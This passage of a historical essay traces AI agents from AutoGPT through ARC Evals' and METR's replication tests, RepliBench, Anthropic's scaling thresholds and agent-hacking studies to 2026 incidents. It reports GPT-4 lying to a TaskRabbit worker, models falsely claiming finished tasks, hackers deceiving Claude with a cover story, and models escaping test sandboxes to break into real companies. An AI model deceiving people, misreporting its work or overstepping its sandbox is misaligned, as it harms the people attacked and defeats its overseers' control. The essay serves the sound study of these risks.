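Some of his readers drew the opposite conclusion from the same program. One argued that if GPT-4 could find its way around the real world, even a crude loop would show it, so AutoGPT's failure was evidence against the whole approach. Another disagreed after months of running Dungeons & Dragons games in ChatGPT, where a better way of summarising earlier play had improved the game a great deal. Later measurements, such as Qi and colleagues' trip-planning tests, support the first reader's view that most of the ability comes from the model. But they count against his conclusion, because the loop was sound and needed a better model.

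Around the end of 2024, Herd reviewed his predictions and was no longer sure that agents had changed the alignment landscape. Progress had been slower than he expected, and he gave two technical reasons. Models had not learned step-by-step reasoning well from ordinary text, because people seldom write down every step, so companies had to train them for it specifically. Agents had also struggled to read web pages until they could process them as images. He added that the large companies had been more interested in better models than in better agents, although he thought this was changing. He still expected agents built on language models to be the first transformative and dangerous AGIs, and still thought their tendency to follow instructions made them easier to control. In 2023 he had been wrong about the date because he assumed that a loop that was easy to start would also be easy to make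 reliable. Agents run by ordinary users did not become a mass phenomenon until OpenClaw in 2026.

Mowshowitz expected little from AutoGPT in the short term and was glad that it existed. He thought people would turn language models into agents whatever anyone advised, since they had just done so. The worst case was then what he called an agent overhang, in which models improve for years without scaffolds until someone adds one to a superhuman model. People would then face a highly capable agent without having practiced on weaker ones. If people build agents early, the agents get more capable gradually, and their small accidents serve as warnings. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, later made a related case for sharing information about agents.

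The argument depends on people heeding the warnings. ChaosGPT was a fair test of this. A user of the AutoGPT forum wrote "This is not funny", but Vice's reporter disagreed. An agent that fails in a funny way can lead people to treat agents as a joke. Early agents also attract money and engineers, which may take away some of the time that the warnings are supposed to provide.

Mowshowitz's main opponent was Sarah Constantin, a writer who accepted that a powerful goal-driven AI would be an existential risk but did not think AutoGPT was a step towards one. She thought a dangerous agent would need a model of cause and effect, and goals that stay fixed while its understanding of the world changes. She did not expect AI to have either in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s, partly because she saw little financial incentive to develop them. Mowshowitz was confident that she was wrong about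 the incentive, because a working agent would be enormously valuable. He was less sure about the rest, and conceded that AutoGPT lacked stable goals.

He also made a long list of predictions. He thought the successful agents would at first be "less universal, less auto, and more bounded", with people checking for errors and approving actions. He also thought anyone who let an agent read their email would risk prompt injection, where text planted by an attacker takes over the agent's instructions. He expected most of the list to look silly by the end of May, but these were good guesses.

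### Bengio on goal-driven AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, used AutoGPT for a narrower purpose in May 2023. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, set out a chain of hypotheses and claims:

1. Brains are biological machines, so machines can have human-level intelligence.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because it can copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read far faster.
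3. People already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so a goal-directed AI smarter than people is possible.
4. Such a system could be catastrophically harmful unless its goals reliably included human well-being, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

In 2023, Bengio answered the obvious objection that the most capable AI systems did not pursue goals at all. He said that language models had hardly any agency of their own, but that people could make them pursue goals, "as shown with Auto-GPT". He then described the simplest route to disaster, in which the method for building a rogue AI becomes public and one genocidal person uses it. His scenario resembles ChaosGPT, but with a competent AI, though he did not mention ChaosGPT in making that point.

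AutoGPT proved less than this sentence suggests. It let anyone give a language model a goal, but the model could not pursue that goal for long. AutoGPT is therefore evidence only that a language model is easy to turn into an agent. Bengio's conclusion still stands, because his argument concerns future systems. His preferred remedy was to limit the agency of AI systems, which is close to Karnofsky's position of 2012. By the time Bengio argued for it in 2023, tens of thousands of people had bookmarked AutoGPT.

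### The argument that agents lower the risk

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini drew the most hopeful conclusion, in an essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They argued that "language agents" such as AutoGPT avoid three known problems, unlike systems that learn by trial and reward.

Designers of reward-based systems often reward the wrong thing. In one boat-racing game, the designers rewarded an AI for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing. A user can tell a language agent to win the race, and the model has enough common sense to interpret that correctly. Reward-based systems also treat means as ends. One AI trained where keys were scarce, and it kept collecting them even when it had more keys than chests to open. A language agent can be told that keys are only for opening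 chests. Its goals and plans are also in a text file that anyone can read, while a trained network's aims are encoded in numbers that are hard to interpret.

To quantify the benefit, they used an earlier estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divided the risk from losing control of AGI into steps. Each probability below assumes that AGI exists and that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
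|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **All four together** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** |

The multiplication is correct, but the reductions are illustrative. The essay's evidence doesn't show that readable plans make a step ten times less likely rather than two times. The reductions in more than one row also depend largely on readability, so if readability fails, those reductions fail together.

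Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case for the safety of language agents could fail in several ways. They argued that the model inside an agent would have no chance to pursue its own aims, because nothing in its prompt reveals that its outputs drive an agent. This was already untrue of AutoGPT, whose prompts listed the commands available to the model. They also knew of an experiment in which models explained their answers without mentioning what had influenced them, but set it aside after failing to reproduce it with GPT-4. Finally, they treated language agents and reward-based training as alternatives. Companies have since combined the two by training language models to use tools, largely by rewarding success, which brings back the risk that the model learns to earn reward in ways its designers did not intend.

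The estimate also leaves out deliberate misuse, as the essay acknowledges. An agent that faithfully follows plain English instructions is safer in the essay's sense, but also more useful to whoever typed in ChaosGPT's goals.

They recommended that anyone investing in agents invest in this kind, because it would be safer than the alternatives. Ozyrus had reached a similar view of the design's safety and wanted alignment researchers to start working on it at once. A commenter replied that because these agents were so easy to build, a small team could make a sudden jump in capability whenever a stronger model came out, which he called "a recipe for disaster".

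### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter

AutoGPT came out 16 days after GPT-4 and about a week after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users two months after its launch. Separating the letter's effect on the public from AutoGPT's would take one poll between the two and another soon after AutoGPT, but ordinary polls are months apart. Metaculus, a forecasting site, and the Future of Life Institute published forecasts from a workshop on 16 May, and their write-up linked to Herd's post. Some forecasters were evidently thinking about agents, but forecasts from May alone can't show what they would have estimated in March.

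Bengio had signed the pause letter before AutoGPT existed, so the program did not cause his alarm. In his May essay he wrote that superintelligence looked closer than most people had expected a year earlier, and he attributed this to advances in language models generally. Musk had also called for a pause. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) reported that in mid-April he announced a rival to ChatGPT, which he accused of liberal bias. His fear concerned chatbots and the firms behind them, and his response was again to build a competitor.

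Even if every first-week view of the ChaosGPT video came from a different person, its audience was about a thousandth the size of ChatGPT's early following. News reports brought the story to more people, but AutoGPT probably accounted for only a small part of the rise in public concern that spring.

AutoGPT's effect is easier to see among people who work on alignment, because they mentioned it by name. Two forum posts on 12 April had AutoGPT in their titles. One was about how to align such agents, and the other was about whether AutoGPT should revive interest in an older safety proposal. More posts on agents and scaffolds followed through July. ChatGPT and the pause letter do not explain why these authors turned to scaffolds in particular. GPT-4 made the agents possible, but AutoGPT and BabyAGI gave people specific examples to write about. The effect on research priorities seems to have been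 modest, though. At the end of 2024 Herd still thought that too few people were working on the alignment of agents, as opposed to the models inside them.

### What people built next

VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrote that spring that agents were speeding up the AI race. Some investment followed. Richards formed a company around AutoGPT, which announced $12 million in funding in October 2023, and Redpoint's *AutoGPT* confirms that the venture capital firm took part in the company's seed round that year. AgentGPT, a version that runs in a web browser, raised $2.75 million, according to SignalBase's *AgentGPT Secures $2.75M in Seed Funding for Revolutionary Business Solutions*.

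These sums are small compared with what investors had already committed. By mid-April 2023, Adept had raised $415 million and Inflection, another start-up working on AI assistants, had raised $225 million. Their combined total is more than 50 times AutoGPT's later round, and none of it can have been a response to AutoGPT. LangChain had also just raised $10 million.

Research on agents grew quickly during 2023, but much of it was under way before AutoGPT and BabyAGI appeared. In April, a team from Stanford and Google published an experiment with 25 language-model characters in a simulated town, too soon after AutoGPT's release to be a reaction to it. BabyAGI more plausibly influenced engineering. According to AgentWiki, its task list helped shape LangChain's plan-and-execute agent and CrewAI, a later framework for teams of agents, although other programmers could easily have arrived independently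 at the idea of planning before acting.

The programs probably brought capable agents forward only slightly, if at all, because agents were held back by the underlying model rather than the scaffold. Thousands of volunteers could rearrange the prompts but couldn't train a better GPT-4. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, described the agents of the time as short-lived and limited by their context windows.

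Richards's company has also moved away from the original AutoGPT, which chose its own steps. AI Engineer, an organisation for AI developers, describes the company's current product as a platform on which users connect blocks for AI models, outside services and conditional logic. That is closer to what Anthropic calls a workflow than to an agent. The original program is still available as AutoGPT Classic.

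## ARC Evals' replication tests and the funding of agent measurement, 2023

Toran Bruce Richards told ARC Evals that AutoGPT was partly inspired by a description of the team's safety test of GPT-4. The description appeared in the system card, a document about the model's risks that OpenAI published when it released GPT-4. ARC Evals, an outside team, had tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. ARC Evals thought someone would soon have built a program like AutoGPT anyway, because the makers of LangChain had developed their software independently and earlier.

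ARC Evals was a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded. Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, led the team. It later became a separate organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

### From a worry to a list of tasks

Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to obtain resources, copy itself and keep running without human help. Such a system might earn or steal money, rent a server, install itself there and start again. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview from June 2023, Barnes said she concentrated on dangers of this kind because an agent could do damage without people running it. Most technologies do limited damage when they go wrong, she argued, because a person has to decide when to use them. METR later made a stronger claim on its website, that if harmful systems could replicate and resist shutdown, it would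 be difficult to set any upper limit on the damage.

Replication also seemed likely to come before dangers that require more capability. A system that could set off Good's intelligence explosion could presumably make a small change to its own scaffold without breaking it, so a model that can't do that is probably far from setting one off. The test misses other dangers, though, since a model that only answers questions could still help somebody make a biological weapon.

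Barnes set the threshold low on purpose. A model would cross it if it could plausibly replicate "assuming no human resistance", so a model could cross the line and still be easy to catch and shut down. Her team turned the threshold into a test in four steps:

1. Think of the easiest route by which an AI could take over, and pick out the hardest parts of it.
2. Write those parts as tasks, such as using a credit card to set up a server that runs a copy of the model.
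3. Put the model in a scaffold with some tools and let it try.
4. Find out where it fails, supply a better tool or correct the mistake, and let it carry on.

The fourth step exists because users keep finding better tools and prompts after a model's release. The testers wanted to know how well the model did that day and how well it might do in a year. Sometimes they asked it for several possible actions and chose the best, or corrected a fact it had invented. If it then got stuck on something else, they knew the invented fact had not been the only obstacle. But this help takes a lot of staff time and depends on the tester's judgement, which is awkward in a test that might decide whether a company can release a product.

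The simple scaffold let the model run commands on a computer, write out its reasoning, or hand a subtask to a new copy of itself. Early in 2023 the team tried it with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and asked the model to change the scaffold's code so that each prompt would show how much of the context window was left. The first copy sensibly delegated a search for code that already dealt with the window. The second copy ran the search, got a blank result, and wrote a summary of matches that did not exist. The model also tended to delete all the files on its server.

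### GPT-4 and the hired worker

OpenAI gave the team early access to several versions of GPT-4 but did not let them fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task). The team also did not get the final version, which had a longer context window and solved some problems better.

GPT-4 could not yet browse the web, so a person clicked links and described pages when the model's output called for it. Barnes thought this hardly affected the conclusions, because other people were already building web access for models, and it existed by June.

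The episode people remember involves a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 could not solve one, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason in writing, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A 2023 model could evidently produce a convincing lie when one helped with its task. The episode is much weaker evidence of autonomy, because a person did the model's browsing.

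The team found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating. Barnes was impressed by how quickly the model could work with a confusing arrangement of servers and programs that she later struggled to explain to people. It was worse at applying its knowledge. Its plan for phishing, or tricking people into handing over passwords, resembled a blog post warning potential victims, and it would send out the link to a fake website before building the site.

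### The twelve tasks

In August 2023 ARC Evals published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Megan Kinniment and colleagues. They built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks. One easy task was finding a password in a computer's files. Harder ones included phishing a particular person and setting up an openly available language model on a new server, which is most of what self-copying requires.

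The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made partial progress on some others. In the phishing task, which targeted a volunteer, an agent using GPT-4 researched the person online, wrote a reasonable email and made an unconvincing copy of a Harvard login page. A person approved every action on the web, and an experimenter played the part of anyone the agent might have deceived.

ARC Evals called this a pilot study. Kinniment and colleagues warned that the next generation of models, with perhaps 100 times the effective computing power, might succeed where these had failed. They also expected that fine-tuning the existing models would produce much better agents.

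### What ARC Evals held back

ARC Evals already knew of one person who had built an agent after reading about its work. Its 2023 report therefore omitted complete records of the agents' runs and more detailed notes on what the agents did well and badly. ARC Evals invited safety researchers to ask for access and planned to show some of the material to AI companies and policymakers.

ARC Evals admitted that the decision went against its own best guess, which was that a more complete report would have lowered the overall risk and done relatively little to advance dangerous abilities. It broadly agreed with an essay by Christiano on this point, though with less confidence, and its staff disagreed among themselves. It also guessed that most people with a stake in the matter would have approved of one. But some people who read a draft had "significant concerns", and there had been little public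 discussion, so it chose caution "for the time being".

Deferring to worried reviewers is a reasonable defence against the unilateralist's curse, but it lets a few objectors block something that would have helped. In this case the caution probably achieved little. AutoGPT's code had been public for four months, and anyone could still read the short description of the test that had inspired Richards in the system card. The missing records might have helped someone debug an agent, but they would also have let other researchers judge how close the failures were to success.

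METR met the same problem again in November 2026, with less control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) considers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a safety reason, but any company would also want to keep such information from its competitors.

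### Replication and autonomy since 2023

In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released *RepliBench*, a more thorough version of the test. It divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and continuing to run while people try to regain control. In 15 of the 20 task families, the best of the seven models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. At the hardest setting, this was true in 9 families.

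The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed a simple identity check, for which some drew a crude ID card with basic graphics software. They also had trouble stealing well-protected weights and setting up agents that would keep running. A model that cannot do these tasks probably cannot replicate itself, but succeeding at each one separately would not prove that it can. Some failures were ambiguous because models sometimes reported finishing a task when they had done nothing, or refused after identifying the environment as simulated.

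METR continued to assess replication but became better known for a broader measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with about 50% reliability. In November 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged that the model added little risk of replication. About three months later the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was around 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is so wide partly because METR had few tasks of that length.

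According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the time horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. But on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes to be illegitimate. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its full title adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress is still exponential for some abilities but that models are weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

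The closest thing to the original worry is now what METR calls a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises it as finding that those agents plausibly had the "ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes the reassuring half of the finding, that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. That reassurance rested largely on the assumption that someone would resist, whereas Barnes's 2023 threshold had assumed no resistance.

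### A line in company policies

In her June 2023 interview, Barnes said that a company should have to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, not only before releasing one. Anthropic adopted a rule of this general kind on 19 September, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to put stated safeguards in place if a model reached a stated level of ability. A model could reach the level called ASL-3 by, among other things, showing early signs of being able to replicate, according to the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

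Another post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, quotes the warning threshold that Anthropic later used. A model reached it by succeeding on at least half of five tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. A task counted as a success if any one of ten attempts worked, so a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would pass a task about 52% of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Allowing ten attempts is appropriate for a warning, since a program loose on the internet could also try repeatedly.

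The threshold closely resembles ARC Evals' work, and Anthropic and ARC Evals were already partners, so the tests very probably influenced it. But the second version of the policy, in October 2024, downgraded replication to a "checkpoint", and *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* criticises Anthropic for not explaining why. The website Live in the Future reports that the version of February 2026 dropped it altogether. Three months later, researchers got one of Anthropic's models to copy itself to other computers in most of their attempts, though they had told it to do so and had chosen machines with known weaknesses. Anthropic may have had good grounds for thinking other dangers more urgent, but it removed the threshold just as its models were acquiring the ability to replicate.

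The broader idea of conditional promises had more influence. Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that the same principles had informed laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this credit, but the dates are consistent with its account. Other companies and legislators adopted the form of the policy more than its concern with replication, and the stricter safeguards Anthropic activated in May 2025 were mainly against chemical and biological weapons.

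Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it conceded that this mostly had not happened. Its models came close to thresholds, but the tests were not good enough to show whether they had passed them, so Anthropic had only a weak case to make to others.

The threshold that matters most at the end of 2026 concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, it is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic said in documents for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this condition. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

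### Open Philanthropy pays for benchmarks

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for agents built from language models. Some experts thought such agents would outperform professionals at almost everything within five to twenty years, while others thought they would soon run into basic limits. Existing benchmarks could not settle the disagreement, since most tested chatbots on exam-style questions, and the few for agents used games or simple errands on the web. In a second, broader call, Open Philanthropy offered to fund other evidence about the effects of language models, such as randomised trials and opinion polls.

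Open Philanthropy wanted early warning of three abilities: replacing people in professions that employ much of the workforce, causing destruction on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, and greatly speeding up research, especially on AI. It also wanted benchmarks on which high scores would worry sceptics and low scores would reassure people who expected a catastrophe soon. This required tasks from real jobs and a scale on which scores would rise gradually. The hardest tasks were to be at least as consequential as the hardest in Kinniment and colleagues' study or those in Anthropic's policy.

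Within four months of publication, ARC Evals' test had therefore become a standard for other people's tests. Personal ties may have helped, since Ajeya Cotra, who led the call and wrote most of it, is married to Christiano. Open Philanthropy disclosed the marriage in the text.

The call closed in July 2024 after $25 million in grants, about twice what the company behind AutoGPT had raised. The largest of the five grants described here, $2,937,000, went to Percy Liang at Stanford for a test of agents' hacking ability (Open Philanthropy, *Stanford University LLM cyberoffense benchmark*). Princeton received two grants, $1,045,620 for Karthik Narasimhan's work on software engineering (Good Ventures, *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*) and $863,143 for a team under Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI (Longterm Wiki, *Princeton University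 — AI R&D Benchmark*). Matthew Kenney received $397,350 to measure how far agents could speed up AI research (Open Philanthropy, *Matthew Kenney language model capabilities benchmarking*). The fifth grant, to Carnegie Mellon University, caused an argument.

### The OpenDevin complaint

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were building agents. Narasimhan had written on LinkedIn that his goal was "to build intelligent agents". Graham Neubig, who led the Carnegie Mellon project, had co-founded All Hands AI, whose main project was OpenDevin, an open-source agent that writes software. Another reader wrote that the grant seemed to be paying for OpenDevin directly.

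The grant's stated purpose does not support that stronger charge. Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University benchmark for web-based tasks* describes $547,452 for a test based on the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. The weaker charge is harder to dismiss, because a grant for one part of a professor's work can free time and money for another, and a good benchmark gives people who build agents a score to improve. Open Philanthropy had refused to consider projects whose main aim was a better agent, but it required every applicant to try at least one agent on the new tasks. At a webinar for applicants, Max Nadeau, who helped draft the call, said he expected some of the effort to go into making a capable agent and most of it to go into measurement.

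In one reply on the forum, the writer argued that funding the useful half of someone's work can be right even if the other half does harm, and that a benchmark suits this approach better than most projects because a funder can see whether it got one. The writer also thought "advancing capabilities" was too crude a label, since it covers some of the best things people could be doing and some of the worst. But the writer doubted this grant, suspecting that most projects like it turn out to be underwhelming.

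Any speed-up was probably small. The Carnegie Mellon grant was little more than a thousandth of what Adept had raised to build agents by spring 2023. Open Philanthropy had surveyed people about the general objection before issuing the call, and decided that the benefits outweighed a real risk.

### The idea and the measurements

The agents tested in 2023 failed at nearly everything that mattered. These results were reassuring, so they can't have caused the alarm that led Anthropic to write a replication threshold and Open Philanthropy to spend $25 million on agent measurement. ARC Evals had described a danger in enough detail that other people could test for it, at a time when GPT-4 had made the danger easier to believe in. Open Philanthropy's own explanation began with the "surprisingly rapid progress" of models like GPT-4, so ARC Evals' sketch had more influence on what the funder paid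 people to measure than on whether it was worried.

Later measurements did change at least one person's timeline. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who had left Open Philanthropy for METR, forecast how long a software task the best model would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. Her central guess was 24 hours, when the current figure was about five. By 5 March METR's estimate had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative". This evidence is unusually clean because she was judging the same ability on the same scale less than two months apart, and she named the new figure as her reason. However, she works for the organisation that produced the figure, and a sceptic might need more than a single estimate with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

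## Hacking agents built from public models, 2024–2026

The agents that ARC Evals tested in 2023 failed at most of the harder tasks. In February 2024 a group under Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, reported that an agent could commit a narrower kind of crime, breaking into a website, without help. The group published three papers on such agents that year. Each sketches the agent's design and reports how often it succeeded, but leaves out the prompts that made it work. People have since used agents for real break-ins, which raises the question of whether the attackers needed the published sketches.

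### Three agents from Illinois

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, gave a language model a web browser, a terminal and six public documents about web hacking. In a detailed prompt, they encouraged it to be creative and change tactics after a failure. The scaffold took as few as 85 lines of code. They built test websites with 15 different flaws, such as one that lets a visitor read the site's database. They did not tell the agent which flaw to look for, and they gave it five attempts of ten minutes each.

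GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws. The group then tried it on about 50 real websites that looked old and neglected. It found one flaw, on a site that did not record personal information.

In April the group moved on to real software. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, reproduced 15 known flaws in a sealed environment. A "one-day" flaw is already public, but some users of the software have not yet repaired it. Fourteen of the flaws came from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, a public catalogue of software flaws. The agent, a ReAct loop in 91 lines of code running GPT-4, exploited 13 of the 15 when given the catalogue's description of each flaw, and only one without it.

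In June, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) tried to close that gap with a team of agents. The April agent had tended to pick one type of attack and never go back to try another, so the team had a planner to explore the site and a manager to choose among six agents, most of them specialists in one type of attack.

| Paper | Targets | GPT-4, best of five attempts | GPT-4, single attempt | Other models, best of five |
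|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 15 flaws in test websites | 73% | 43% | GPT-3.5 7%, eight open models 0% |
| April 2024 | 15 known flaws, with descriptions | 87% | 40% | GPT-3.5 and eight open models 0% |
| June 2024, as revised | 14 known flaws, without descriptions | 42% | 18% | two open models 0% |

The last row replaces an earlier result of 8 flaws out of 15, which had already been reported by news sites such as Tech Newsday in *GPT-4 Autonomously Hacks Zero-Day Security Flaws with 53% Success Rate*. The term "zero-day", which normally means a flaw that the people running the software don't know about, has also caused confusion. All 14 flaws were in the public catalogue and were merely newer than GPT-4's training data, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes them as unpublished.

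### Whether GPT-4 looked up the answers

The security researcher Chris Rohlf criticised the first two papers within days of reading them. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), he pointed out that ordinary programs had automated many of the same attacks for years. Without a comparison with those programs, nobody could tell whether GPT-4 gave an attacker any advantage.

Rohlf (2024) raised a more damaging objection to the April paper in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. He found public exploits, or ready-made attack code, for 11 of the flaws. Most were a few lines long, and the official entry for each flaw linked to them. The agent could search the web, so it may simply have fetched the code and run it. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 one of the descriptions without web access, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public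 exploits contained.

Fang and colleagues had noted that 11 of their 15 flaws were newer than GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 could not have memorised attacks on those flaws, but it could have found them by searching the web. Another of their results also supports Rohlf. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them. If it had been writing its own attacks, knowing where the flaw was should have helped it more. The descriptions may have been useful mainly as search terms, although five cases are too few to be sure.

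On a security mailing list, Koshy (2024) answered that what matters is how fast people can attack compared with how fast others can repair, and that the repairers were falling behind. Criminals can search the web too, so Rohlf's objection weakens the claim about GPT-4's ability more than it weakens the warning to anyone slow to install updates.

The June paper partly answers Rohlf, though it does not mention him. The researchers checked by hand that the agents had not searched for the flaws, and the team of agents still exploited 42% of them. Kang's group then built a larger test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), from 40 critical flaws. Agents using GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, could exploit up to 13% without a description and 25% with one. This suggests that the earlier, smaller set had been easy, but it does not refute the 87% of the year before, because the flaws and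 the model were different.

Rohlf was probably right about the GPT-4 of April 2024. He also wrote that it was "simply not true" that the models of the time were dangerous for cybersecurity, but newer models soon made that judgement out of date. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, as scoring 90% on the first version of CVE-Bench. An audit had found problems with how that version measured success, but they probably don't explain most of such a large rise.

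### The missing prompts

In February 2024 the group decided on its own to withhold the details, because it judged that publishing them would do more harm than good. It told OpenAI about the results before publication. By April OpenAI had explicitly asked the group not to release the prompts, and in June the group withheld both code and prompts at the company's request. It offered the details of the first two agents to researchers who asked.

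Security researchers often describe an attack in general terms and withhold the working version until the flaw is fixed. That custom fits this case poorly, because the flaws were already public and OpenAI could not patch GPT-4's general ability to write code and use a browser. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the request, since its product was doing the hacking. Rohlf thought attackers probably had similar tools already, so the secrecy mainly hurt defenders. Without a record of the searches, nobody could settle his dispute with the group over whether the agent had copied the exploits.

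The missing material had some value to an attacker at first. In the February tests, GPT-4's success rate fell from 73% to 13% without the detailed prompt and the six documents. Someone who copied only the published outline would have had a poor hacking agent until they wrote a good prompt. That was no longer much of an obstacle by 2026, when the security company Forescout found that the best models could find and exploit flaws without complex prompts.

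Kang's group had become more open by then. It released code and data with *CVE-Bench* and directed readers to an appendix for the prompts of the agents it tested, including an improved version of the 2024 team of agents. AutoGPT, whose code had been public since 2023, performed best of those agents over five attempts.

### A spying campaign run through Claude Code

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group and broke into a handful of their targets.

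The hackers chose the targets, and their software divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so that each job looked legitimate on its own. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing an attack, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next stage. Claude also claimed to have stolen passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check what it told them.

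Anthropic based these figures on its own records, and it sells AI, which the same report recommends to defenders. But it also had reason to be embarrassed by the case, which makes the basic facts more believable.

Like the agent team in the Illinois paper of June 2024, the hackers' system had one program handing out work to specialised agents. They had little need of the paper to think of this, since AutoGPT could start helper agents in 2023 and Claude Code came with the agent loop built in. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) had described an agent for taking control of Linux computers four months before the first Illinois paper. Most of the hackers' tools were open-source programs that professional security testers use, and the hackers' own engineering work was mainly to connect these to Claude.

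The larger differences from 2024 were that the hackers of 2025 used a more capable model and had to deceive it with a cover story. The Illinois papers would not have helped them invent one. Fang and colleagues had found that OpenAI's service did nothing to block their agent.

### Break-ins during safety tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, and that OpenAI had lowered their safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read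 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's internal systems.

Two days later Anthropic began searching its test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found in 141,006 runs. An outside firm, Irregular, had built exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

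- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and kept going after it had recognised that the systems were real.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to a public software library. Fifteen real computers downloaded and ran it within about an hour.
- An unreleased research model scanned some 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

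Anthropic later found a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In all four cases, one copy of Claude worked alone, without a team of specialist agents like the one Kang's group had built around GPT-4. In the first three, Claude got in using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

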